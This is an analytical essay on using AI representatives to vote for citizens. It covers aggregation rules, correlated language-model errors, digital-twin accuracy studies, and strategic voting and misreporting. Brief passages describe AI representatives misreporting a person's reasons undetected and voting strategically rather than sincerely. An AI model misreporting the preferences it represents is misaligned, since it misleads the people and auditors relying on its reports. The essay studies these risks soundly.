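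People who deliberate produce reasons as well as preferences, and a group may want its decision to rest on reasons it accepts. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in the 1980s that this causes a problem for courts with several judges. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a general theory of the problem, now known as the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. They agree that the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant did a certain act and the contract prohibited it.

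| | Did the defendant do it? | Did the contract prohibit it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view is not. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion that follows from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

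The same could happen in a city that had agreed to build a bus lane only if the lane would shorten journeys and the city could afford it. If AI representatives report only "yes" or "no", the city can count only their conclusions. Once they also report their reasons, somebody has to decide whether to count the reasons or the conclusions, and the outcome may depend on that decision.

The decision also affects what makes a good representative. Suppose Judge 2's AI representative correctly votes "not liable" but wrongly reports that the judge thinks the contract prohibited the act and the defendant did not do it. This mistake makes no difference if the court counts conclusions, but if it counts premises, a majority now holds that the defendant did not do the act, and the verdict changes from liable to not liable. An auditor who checked only the representative's vote would find nothing wrong.

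List reports that some theorists prefer counting premises because this commits the group to the reasons for its decision. Counting conclusions requires less of people, since they can reach the same result for different reasons. It may also be unclear which statements are the premises, and anyone who can choose them may be able to change the outcome.

More generally, a group cannot always accept every combination of views, follow the majority on every question and remain consistent, though it can do any two of the three. Deliberation might help by narrowing the range of views, much as it might make preferences single-peaked, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

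### Many small discussions

*Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) studies how much discussion could improve a decision even if it never changed anyone's basic preferences. As in the earlier model of sortition, citizens and options are points in a space, and an option's social cost is its total distance from all citizens. Random groups of k citizens each discuss two options and choose one. Option A beats option B if most groups that compare them choose A. The Copeland rule then elects the option that wins the most of these contests, counting a tie as half a win.

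In the averaging model, a group chooses whichever of the two options has the lower total distance from its members, so a member who cares strongly can persuade members who are nearly indifferent. Suppose A is at 0 on a line and B is at 1. Sixty per cent of citizens are at 0.45 and slightly prefer A, while the other 40 per cent are at 1 and strongly prefer B. B has the lower total distance from the citizens, but A would win an ordinary majority vote.

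In a group of three, one strong supporter of B outweighs two people who slightly prefer A. The group therefore chooses A only if nobody in it prefers B, which happens about 22% of the time (0.6³), so B wins. If only 20% of citizens strongly preferred B, B would still have the lower social cost, but 51% of groups of three would contain no B supporters, and A would win. With groups of four, that share would fall to 41%, and B would win again.

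In the random choice model, stronger feelings make a win more likely but don't guarantee it. A group with one strong supporter of B and two people who slightly prefer A would choose B about 83% of the time.

Goel and colleagues proved the following upper limits on distortion, again measured by social cost.

| Group size | Averaging model | Random choice model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.41 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
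| 4 | No separate figure | 1.91 |

Without discussion, no deterministic rule based only on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3, and no randomized one can guarantee a distortion below 2.11. Discussion in groups of three is enough to bring distortion below 3 in the averaging model, and groups of four bring it below 2.11 in the random choice model. Discussion in pairs does worse than the best rule without discussion, but better than the Copeland rule without discussion, which has a distortion of 5.

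The figure of 2.78 comes from a limit on how far the choices of small groups can differ from the average citizen's preference. Each citizen's preference between two options is scored from −1 to 1 by how much closer the citizen is to one than to the other. If at least half of all groups of three choose option W over option X, the average citizen can lean towards X by no more than about 0.25. The social cost of W is then at most (1 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.67, times that of X. The Copeland winner either beats or ties with the best option, or beats or ties with another option that does. The factor therefore applies at most twice, and 1.67² is about 2.78.

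Distortion approaches 1 as the groups grow. In the averaging model, the group size needed to reduce distortion to 1 + ε is proportional to 1/ε and does not depend on the number of options. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. This is an advantage over a single large panel, which needs more members as the number of options increases. Goel and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people become less candid and avoid difficult topics in groups of more than about eight.

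It matters that each group compares only two options at a time. Suppose a city can build one swimming pool. A central site is slightly more than 10 minutes from everybody. For every group of three citizens, another site is exactly 10 minutes from its members and 30 minutes from everyone else. If groups could pick from all the sites, each would unanimously choose its own. Any rule that then picked one of the groups' choices would leave nearly everybody 30 minutes from the pool, so its distortion would be close to 3.

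The results also assume that people know how strongly they feel and convey it accurately to the group. In a more general version of the random choice model, the bounds get worse as the outcome depends less on strength of feeling.

In this model, people's distances from the options stay fixed, and discussion improves the decision by conveying how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. AI representatives that accurately predicted everyone's utilities could supply the same information without discussion. The model therefore gives a good reason to prefer discussion to a simple vote on rankings, but it does not support the stronger claim that preferences form during discussion.

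### Participation, authorisation and accountability

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern the country. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) uses the story to illustrate the old hope of knowing exactly what society wants. Many democratic theorists would object to Multivac even if it always chose the government that the citizens would have elected.

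Supporters of deliberation among citizens argue that people may value taking part in decisions as well as getting the results they want. People may also accept a decision that went against them because they had a say in it. Correctly guessing someone's vote is not the same as having their consent. For example, a woman who knows exactly how her brother would vote still has no right to cast his ballot. Citizens can also ask an elected representative to explain a vote, and can vote that representative out at the next election. If an AI representative votes badly, it may be unclear whether the citizen, the developer or the city is responsible.

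Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, review projects that use language models to summarise opinions, combine them, represent individuals or run discussions. Their examples of representation include the experiment with Brazilian voters and the procedure in which models wrote participants' critiques. They argue against automating the parts of democracy that have value in themselves, and against replacing the fair and transparent procedures people need to resolve conflicting interests and values. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but think the models could help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

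Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. Every poll, algorithm or language model meant to measure one relies on assumptions about what makes a result representative. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people find common ground and reconsider their own views. They warn against making such summaries binding, or using them to justify decisions that politicians have already made.

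Revel and Pénigaud's argument challenges the idea that the quality of representation can be defined separately from the aggregation rule, because it implies that a system has no collective will to match that exists independently of the procedure. Accuracy still matters, because they say a reasonable representation of the public must respond to real changes in people's preferences, and a carelessly built or biased model would not.

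Defenders of AI representatives have a fairly good answer to the concern about authorisation, at least for designs like Hidalgo's that let citizens choose their own algorithm. Somebody who has appointed a representative and can overrule it has arguably given more direct consent than a voter whose candidate lost. This is a weaker answer to the concern about participation, since the system's purpose is to let people take part without spending much time on it. It would answer the concern about accountability only if the law also made clear who is responsible for a representative's mistakes.

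### Citizens who are absent today

The main reply to supporters of deliberation is that most citizens have no part in it today. Brustle and colleagues give the example of the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which met from 2016 to 2018 and had 100 randomly selected members. A country of 5 million people would need 50,000 assemblies of that size for everyone to serve once. Groups of three or four would be easier to organise, but they would still take time that Hidalgo says people lack.

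The alternative for everybody else is usually an election or a referendum. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) describe these as contests to mobilise millions of voters through advertising, social media and attempts to manipulate as well as inform public opinion. If preferences form during the political process, they also form during these contests, which often fall far short of balanced discussion. It is therefore unfair to compare AI representatives only with deliberation at its best.

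Supporters of deliberation can answer that a citizen whose vote is predicted is still absent from the discussion. The Irish assembly also didn't have to decide for everyone, because its work on abortion led to a national referendum. A small group deliberated, and the wider public then voted. AI representatives could play a limited part in this process by informing an assembly of likely objections from citizens outside it, while people still cast the votes.

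## Whether errors in individual representation cancel out

AI representatives' mistakes can reasonably be expected to offset one another across a city's ballots if they are evenly split between directions and unrelated to one another. This happened on a small scale with Ana and Ben, whose representatives each voted for the wrong option while the total was still right. If it also happened across a city, individual accuracy would matter little. However, recent studies of language models suggest that their errors often lean in one direction and are related to one another.

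### Even and uneven errors

Suppose 52% of citizens prefer A to B, and every representative reports the wrong option 20% of the time. On average, A loses 10.4 of its 52 points and gains 9.6 of B's 48, so its reported support is 51.2%. With 1,000 citizens, A wins about 82% of the time, and with 10,000 it wins more than 99%.

If the representatives misread A's supporters 20% of the time but B's supporters only 10% of the time, A still loses 10.4 points but gains only 4.8, so its reported support is 46.4%. Adding citizens makes this worse, because A wins by chance about one time in eight with 100 citizens but less than one time in 1,000 with 1,000 citizens. The representatives in this second case are also more accurate on average, with an error rate of 15.2% instead of 20%, so a city that chose between the two systems by individual accuracy would pick the one that elects the wrong option.

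In general, if a share p of citizens prefer A, and the representatives misread A's supporters at rate a and B's at rate b, then

reported support for A = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If p is 52% and a is 20%, A keeps its majority only if b is above 17.5%. A gap of 2.5 points between the two groups' error rates is enough to change the result, and the gaps between liberals and conservatives in the Brazilian experiment were often larger.

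Errors that are equally common on both sides can also do harm when a decision depends on more than which side is ahead. They pull reported support towards 50%, which doesn't change the winner of a two-way vote but does shrink the margin. If 70% of citizens support a constitutional change and every representative errs 20% of the time, reported support is 62%, and the change fails to reach a two-thirds threshold. In a two-party election under a proportional rule, the same error rate would give a party with 10% support about 26% of the seats.

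A city that knew the error rates could work backwards from the reported figure:

true support = (reported support − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the second example, (0.464 − 0.1)/0.7 gives the correct 52%. But if the city thought b was 13% instead of 10%, it would get just under 50% and declare B the winner. The city would need the human sample described earlier to estimate the rates, and the sample would have to be fairly large for a close vote.

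### Noisy rankings

With more than two options, errors can be uneven even if the model treats all citizens and all options alike. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for aggregation rules that are likely to give the same result on the predicted profile as on the true one. They described the representatives' errors with the Mallows model, which starts from a true ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. The probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to

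φᵈ

where d is the number of pairs of options that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. When φ is close to 0, the prediction is nearly always right, and when φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. Statisticians usually apply the model to people who are all trying to identify one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead gave each citizen a separate true ranking.

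If φ is 0.5, a ranking with one reversed pair is half as likely as the true ranking, and a ranking with three reversed pairs is an eighth as likely. Swapping two neighbours reverses only one pair. Putting a citizen's last choice out of four above the first reverses at least three, because each of the two options in between must also be reversed with either the first or the last. Predicted ballots therefore put neighbouring options in the right order 67% of the time, options two places apart 76% of the time, and the first and last of four options 84% of the time. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of getting a pair in the right order always rises with the distance between the options. Real representatives probably make similar errors, since it is hard to tell from a limited number of answers which of two options a citizen slightly prefers.

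Suppose 60% of citizens rank four options A, B, C, D and 40% rank them B, C, D, A. With φ at 0.5, a large electorate would produce these results:

| | True ballots | Predicted ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 46.5% |
| Rank A first | 60% | 34.7% |
| Rank B first | 40% | 37.3% |
| Average Borda points for A, B, C, D | 1.8, 2.4, 1.4, 0.4 | 1.65, 1.96, 1.45, 0.94 |

A is the Condorcet winner on the true ballots, but B is on the predicted ones. A's supporters rank A and B next to each other, so the two are reversed on a third of their predicted ballots. B's supporters rank them three places apart, so only 16% of theirs are reversed. A therefore loses 20 points and gains about 6.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-option example, but here the noise itself does not favour B, and the uneven error rates come from the citizens' own rankings.

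The Borda order is still B, A, C, D. On a true ballot, the four places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. With this much noise, an option in those places gets on average 2.27, 1.76, 1.24 and 0.73 points on the predicted ballot. The steps are about half as large but still almost equal, so the noise shrinks the differences between the options without changing their order much. It can change the plurality order more easily, because a citizen's favourite comes first on only 53% of predicted ballots and the second choice on 27%. All three rules elect B on the predicted ballots, so somebody who saw only those ballots would find no disagreement between the rules and no sign that a majority had preferred A.

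### What the theorems guarantee

Kahng and colleagues proved that this can happen to any rule that follows pairwise majorities, such as the Copeland rule. These rules return the majority order whenever every pair has a clear winner and there is no cycle. For any amount of Mallows noise and any list of three or more options, there is a profile with large majorities on every pair where, with enough citizens, the predicted ballots will very probably give a different order. The proof uses the same pattern as the earlier example, in which slightly more than half the citizens rank an option first and everybody else ranks it last.

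Their positive theorem concerns the Borda count. It uses β, the share of pairwise comparisons that the representatives predict correctly, which must be above one half. Kahng and colleagues put β at about 0.9 for 412 Food Rescue. That figure alone does not determine the amount of noise, because getting 90% of close comparisons right is much more impressive than getting 90% of easy ones right. A second number, κ, stands for how far apart the compared options were, and a higher κ means noisier predictions. The theorem states that if x beats y by an average of at least 2s Borda points per true ballot, and s is at least Tκ log κ, then

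probability that the predicted ballots also put x above y ≥ 1 − εⁿ

Here n is the number of citizens, ε is any small number, and T depends only on β and ε. If the gap is big enough, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as the electorate grows.

With φ at 0.5, the proof works only if x is more than ten places above y on the average ballot, which is possible with the hundreds of recipient organisations at 412 Food Rescue but not with four options. The Borda order in the example stays the same because of the particular numbers used. Suppose instead that 50.5% of citizens rank four options W, X, Y, Z and 49.5% rank them Y, X, W, Z. W wins the true Borda count, with 2.01 points per ballot to X's 2, but X wins on the predicted ballots, with 1.76 to W's 1.758. A large enough electorate would make that result almost certain.

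Simulations by Kahng and colleagues with 100 voters and 40 options were more encouraging than the theorem. When the true rankings all varied around one shared order, the Borda count reversed no pairs as long as the predictions put neighbouring options in the right order at least 77% of the time (φ ≤ 0.3). With more noise, it reversed some pairs, mostly of options with similar scores.

The negative theorem is about the worst case, and pairwise majorities may do well in ordinary elections. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compared five rules in simulated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates. When the voters' rankings all varied around one shared order, the Copeland rule and the Borda count were the most robust, and plurality was the least. The failure in the example requires an option that one large group puts just ahead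 of its rival and another puts far behind, so it is mainly a concern for a city when a proposal is polarising.

A robust rule is also not necessarily the right one. The Borda count is stable in the example because it elects B on both sets of ballots, although 60% of citizens prefer A. A city that believed in majority rule would have little reason to want this result, but it would have to consider that pairwise majority also elects B when the ballots are predictions. Separability in design fails here, because the rule a city would choose for its citizens' own ballots may not be the one it should choose for their representatives' ballots.

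### Votes in Aarau and the United States

The theorems assume that each representative errs independently and by the same amount. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, tested language models on real votes, where these assumptions may not hold. The published version, *Generative AI voting* (2026), covers more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections, up from 306 elections in the preprint.

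The data came from the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, each treated as a choice between two options, and from Aarau's 2023 vote on its public budget. Aarau's residents chose among 33 real projects and had answered a survey about five hypothetical ones. The models received each voter's demographic details, political views, preferred types of project and views on what makes an outcome fair. They filled in a ballot that asked for a single choice, a list of approvals, a score for each project or a division of points among the projects.

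The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, all several generations old. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the survey were nearly the same as GPT-3.5's, but current models might do considerably better.

The researchers measured how closely two choices agreed by comparing the options in pairs and counting the matches. In the preprint, individual agreement between people and models averaged 82.3% for the US elections, 27.2% for the five-project survey and 5.2% for the 33 real projects. These figures are not directly comparable, since guessing would be right half the time with two options and much less often with 33 projects. A conventional neural network trained on the same information did slightly better than the language models.

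Collective agreement was much higher. The projects that won on the models' ballots had an average agreement of 68.8% with the real winners under two proportional rules, the method of equal shares and Phragmén's rule. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 30.7% higher than under the usual "greedy" rule, which funds projects in order of votes. They conclude that proportional rules make collective decisions resilient to the models' mistakes.

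The models were also less consistent than people across types of ballot. People's choices on different ballots matched 97.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for GPT-3.5 and 78.3% for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B scored higher than GPT-3.5 because it picked the same few projects for many voters, so its higher score is little evidence that it represented them better. Changing the ballot therefore changed what the models reported about the same citizens, before any aggregation rule was applied.

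### Good representation or an insensitive rule

A collective decision can match the human one because the representatives' errors cancelled out, or because the rule would have chosen much the same projects whatever they reported. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares is inherently stable. Cheap projects need little support to win under it, so they tend to keep winning when the ballots change. When the researchers removed 80% of Aarau's voters without replacing them with representatives, 84% of the winning projects still won under equal shares.

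Agreement also depends on how many projects a rule funds. Two random lists of 17 projects out of 33 will have about half their projects in common, while two lists of seven will share about a fifth. Equal shares funded many more projects than the greedy rule, so the researchers also counted only its most popular winners, up to the number the greedy rule funded. This reduced its advantage in agreement from 30.7% to 21.4%. The remaining advantage may come from the stability of cheap projects.

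Equal shares isn't stable in every budget, either. In the earlier budget with 11 voters, one mistaken ballot replaced two of the three funded projects. The result in Aarau is probably partly due to its long list of inexpensive projects.

A better test would apply the rule to ballots from a model that knew nothing about any citizen and see how well the outcome matched. If these generic ballots did nearly as well as the representatives' ballots, the agreement would show little about representation. A city that cares only about the result may find an insensitive rule acceptable, but then it has little need for AI representatives.

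Majumdar and colleagues' test of low turnout comes closer to this comparison because it measures what the representatives add. They used survey answers to identify voters with low political engagement, low digital literacy or low trust in institutions, groups that are more likely to abstain. They removed some of these voters' ballots, measured how far the outcome moved from the full-turnout result, and then replaced the missing ballots with ones generated by GPT-3.5. As a control, they did the same with voters chosen at random.

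Under equal shares, representing up to three quarters of the missing low-engagement voters recovered as much as 50% more of the lost agreement than representing random voters did. The figure was about 40% for voters with low digital literacy and 25% for those with low trust. Removing random voters mostly adds noise, but removing a distinctive group shifts the outcome in a particular direction, and the representatives restored some projects that would otherwise have lost. The proportional rules recovered only 7.5% more than the greedy rule on average, or 6.7% with equal numbers of winners.

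This is useful evidence that even poor representatives can be better than no representation. But the "abstainers" had all voted, which is how the researchers knew their preferences. Real abstainers may differ from voters who resemble them in a survey.

### How accurate current representatives are

The best-known study of individual accuracy is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and language models then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The well-known 85% figure from the first results is the models' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A 2026 revision repeats the study with a current model, Anthropic's Claude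 Opus 5.5, and adds several baselines.

| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on both, and on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
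| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, because a representative can hardly be expected to match answers that people change themselves. Dividing scores by this ceiling makes the results look better than they are, since predicting the most common answer for everybody already reaches 75% of it without representing anyone in particular. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline (59.3%) and the ceiling (79.5%) a model closes. With only demographic details it closes about 5%, and with the interview and survey together about two thirds.

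That is progress in individual representation, at least on these questions. Most gaps between groups also shrank. Accuracy for the best- and worst-predicted political groups differed by 7.9 points with demographic details and 5.2 points with the interview and survey. People's own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points. Gaps by education and income fell to under 3 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

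The model's average answer still differed from the real average by 0.16 standard deviations, down from 0.31 when it had only demographic details. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would be an error of 8 percentage points, which gives the same mean squared error as a random sample of about 40 people. The model's answers also varied too little and followed ideology too closely. Attitudes and ideology had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 in the real answers. This could be a problem for proportional rules, because citizens with mixed views would look more like members of one of two parties.

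In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with questions new to the models. They ran 19 further studies, with 164 outcomes, on participants from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions. They scored each twin by how close its answers were to the person's, with 1 being a perfect match. Twins given all of a person's data averaged 0.748, and twins given only demographic details averaged 0.746. A model told nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

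The extra data did help tell people apart. The correlation between twins and their humans was 0.20 with all the data, 0.15 with demographic details and 0.08 with no data. But 0.20 is weak, and correlations were even lower on political questions. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, though newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not do better overall. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would be about as accurate.

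These two studies are hard to reconcile completely because they differ in their models, their measures and the information the models had about each person. The type of question may matter most. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, yet the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. On economic games played for real money, where people's accounts of themselves are a poorer guide to what they do, the additional data did not help. A citizen who has talked about religion and family may therefore be easy to represent on abortion but not on a new bus lane.

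*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. In its tests on personality questionnaires, many models' predictions for each person stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone.

A system can match a population's answers accurately without modelling individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) trained a system without interviews or individual records and compared its distributions of answers with those in real surveys. On new questions from surveys it had already seen, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using each country's overall figure gave an error of 5.6%. An error of 4.5 points is small for a survey, but it could reverse a vote of 52% to 48%.

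### Errors that representatives share

The idea that large numbers make up for individual mistakes owes much to the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If the voters err independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches one. When the theorem is applied to AI representatives, the "right" answer is whatever most citizens want.

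For errors to cancel out, they must be independent across voters. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time on average, but each has a 75% chance of being right on 70% of questions and only a 25% chance on the other 30%, which are misleading. The majority in a very large group will get all the ordinary questions right and all the misleading ones wrong. Adding voters therefore moves the group's accuracy toward 70% but never above it.

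*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent votes a group of N correlated voters is worth:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two voters' answers. If r is 0.01, a million voters are worth about 100 independent ones, and if r is 0.1, they are worth ten. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point with the variance of the group's average, which stops falling once the shared part of the error is all that remains. When a single language model answered the same reasoning questions repeatedly, the correlations in *Multi-agent Scaling* were between 0.53 and 0.97. At those levels, any number of answers is worth fewer than two independent votes.

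Using different models cancels out fewer errors than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem.

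*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports which errors cancelled when rough numerical estimates from up to 15 small models were averaged. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's usual answer, so this variation averaged out. But the models' usual answers were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of at least 0.6 by several measures. Averaging would have reduced this bias by a factor of nearly 4 if the models' errors had been independent, but on three of four sets of questions it reduced the bias by a factor of 1.04 or less.

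All these tests used questions with a correct answer, and the models were not speaking for particular people. AI representatives have different data about different citizens, which should make their errors less alike. But Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented, so much of the error may be shared. The twins were also more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare for all, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring, which would bias a vote among them on either subject in that direction.

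Shared errors can decide a vote even if they favour neither side in the long run. In the earlier electorate, where 52% prefer A, the wording of half of all proposals might lead the models to misread A's supporters 25% of the time and B's 15% of the time, with the rates reversed on the other half. Each group's error rate would still average 20%, but reported support for A would be either 46.2% or 56.2%. A would lose on half of the proposals, and including more citizens wouldn't help.

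Hidalgo's marketplace of algorithms would protect against this only if the algorithms made different mistakes. If most of them ran on a few similar language models, a million separate choices of representative might provide little diversity.

Some shared errors are easy to even out. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) found that the order of the options affected how GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted. If every representative sees the same list, this bias pushes them all towards the same options. Giving each representative the options in a different random order would spread the effect evenly across the options. A shared misunderstanding of a particular proposal has no such remedy, and the city would have to find it by asking a sample of citizens about the proposal.

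## Whether citizens and their representatives will report preferences truthfully

The errors discussed so far were accidental. Citizens may also mislead their representatives on purpose, and a representative that knows its citizen's preferences perfectly may still misreport them on the ballot. Both can happen because an honest ballot sometimes gives the citizen a worse result than a dishonest one.

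Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, call a voting rule manipulable if, for at least one combination of rankings, some voter can get a better result by misreporting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick one winner from rankings without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. Every such rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship.

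Suppose three citizens use the Borda count to choose among a library, a park, a pool and a gym. Ana ranks them in that order, while Ben and Carla rank the park first, then the library, the pool and the gym. The park wins by 8 points to 7. If Ana tells her AI representative that the park is her last choice, the library wins by 7 points to 6.

Ana's representative is now wrong about her, although it repeats what she told it. If the next vote is between the park and the gym, it will vote for the gym. An auditor who compares its ballots with Ana's answers will find no fault as long as she keeps giving the same answers. If the model pools data from several people, her lie may also affect how it represents her neighbours. Under plurality, which ignores everything below first place, she would have had no reason to hide that she likes the park. The aggregation rule therefore affects the data engineers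 use to build the representatives, even if they never look at the rule.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise. In a city of a million people, one ballot rarely changes the result, so most citizens would gain little by lying. A campaign group that told thousands of supporters how to describe themselves could gain more.

### Rules that make honesty safe

Voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences under majority rule on two options, because voting for the option they like less can only help it win. The same is true of the median rule when preferences are single-peaked. In the earlier example of a park budget, five voters wanted €0, €25, €50, €100 and €100 per resident, and the median was €50. The voter who wants €25 is already below the median, so claiming to want €0 changes nothing, and claiming to want more than €50 would push the result further from €25.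 If the city took the average instead, the result would be €55, and the same voter could lower it to €50 by claiming to want €0.

Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide also gives nobody a reason to lie, but few cities would leave a decision to chance.

The best formal argument for separating representatives from the aggregation rule relied on adding up utilities, which lets citizens gain by exaggerating. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes a remedy that uses payments, found by the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Suppose a bridge costs €100 and three citizens value it at €50, €40 and €30. The total is €120, so the city builds it. Each citizen pays the cost minus the value that the others reported, which comes to €30, €20 and €10. A citizen's report affects whether the city builds the bridge but not how much that citizen pays for it,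 so honesty is always the best choice. However, the payments add up to only €60, and someone else has to pay the other €40. The proof also assumes that people's wealth does not affect how much they would pay.

### Representatives that vote strategically

Now suppose that the representatives know everyone's preferences perfectly and the city uses plurality.

| Share of citizens | True ranking | Sincere vote | Strategic vote |
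|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | A | A |
| 35% | B, A, C | B | B |
| 25% | C, B, A | C | B |
| Winner | | A, with 40% | B, with 60% |

C has no chance of winning, and C's supporters prefer B to A, so their representatives vote for B. A switch by slightly more than a fifth of them would be enough to change the result. Individual accuracy, by the usual measure, has fallen, because a quarter of all representatives no longer vote for their citizen's favourite. Yet B, the new winner, is the Condorcet winner, and 60% of citizens prefer it to A. Strategic voting can also elect an option that most citizens like less, as when Ana's lie elected the library although two of the three citizens preferred the park.

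Let s be the way the representatives turn the true profile P into ballots. The outcome is F(s(P)), so a city with strategic representatives and plurality gets the same results as one with sincere representatives and a different rule, G, where G(P) = F(s(P)). In this example, G gives the same result as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices. Instant-runoff voting would eliminate C and elect B.

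Economists call the general version of this result the revelation principle. Given any procedure and any equilibrium of it, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by departing alone, we can build a new procedure in which people report their preferences and the procedure carries out the matching equilibrium strategies for them. Anyone who could gain by lying in the new procedure could have gained in the old one by switching to the strategy of the person they pretend to be. Since nobody could, honesty is an equilibrium of the new procedure, and it leads to the same outcome. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns the stronger requirement that honesty be the best choice whatever the other voters do.

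The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cautions that a procedure can have several equilibria. In a large electorate, the sincere votes in the table are also an equilibrium, because no single representative could change the result. We therefore can't determine G without knowing how the representatives coordinate. If a city debated plurality in public and then let representatives vote strategically, it would be using a rule that nobody had debated.

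Human voters already use opinion polls to vote strategically. AI representatives might do it better, especially if they could see one another's predicted ballots. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) presents a test of this ability but does not yet report results for any model. The test has 600 elections with five voters each, under five voting rules. The model sees the other four ballots, and some instructions ask it to vote honestly while others ask it to get the best possible result. In half the elections, it could gain by misreporting its preferences. A ballot chosen at random takes advantage of 22% of these opportunities, so a model has to do much better than that to count as strategic. The paper cites earlier work in which neural networks with limited information learned to manipulate the Borda count more easily than instant-runoff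 voting.

### Whether to forbid strategic representatives

If a city required every representative to vote for its citizen's stated favourite, a C supporter who preferred B to A and expected a close race between them would have a reason to name B. The requirement would shift strategic voting from representatives to citizens and make the reported preferences less accurate.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves a general version of this point. The ballot a representative casts depends on how its citizen describes themselves. The most the citizen can gain by lying is the difference between the best ballot they could get with any description and the one they get with an honest description. Honesty is therefore the best choice exactly when the representative is "loyal", meaning that it casts the best of these ballots when the citizen is honest. A restriction on the representative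 rewards lying if it blocks that ballot for an honest citizen but allows it for one who gives a different description.

Dube tested this on 25 language models from five companies, which bid for a client in simulated auctions. The models didn't know that their bids would be subject to a cap, which counted only 40% of any amount above 40. A client who valued the item at 200 would want to bid 100, but the cap reduced that bid to 64. The client could restore it to 100 by claiming to value the item at about 380. With every model, clients gained by exaggerating, and for 17 of the models the best claim averaged 1.76 times the true value. Because Dube imposed the cap and most of the models bid exactly as the theory recommends, the test mainly confirms what could be calculated in advance.

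Citizens can still have an incentive to lie to a loyal representative. Dube's theorem takes the other representatives' behaviour as given, but those representatives may react. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people whose software agents learn from repeated interaction with one another. They show that users generally have reasons to misreport to their own agents, and that this can lead to outcomes very different from those standard analysis predicts.

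### When people tell their representatives too little

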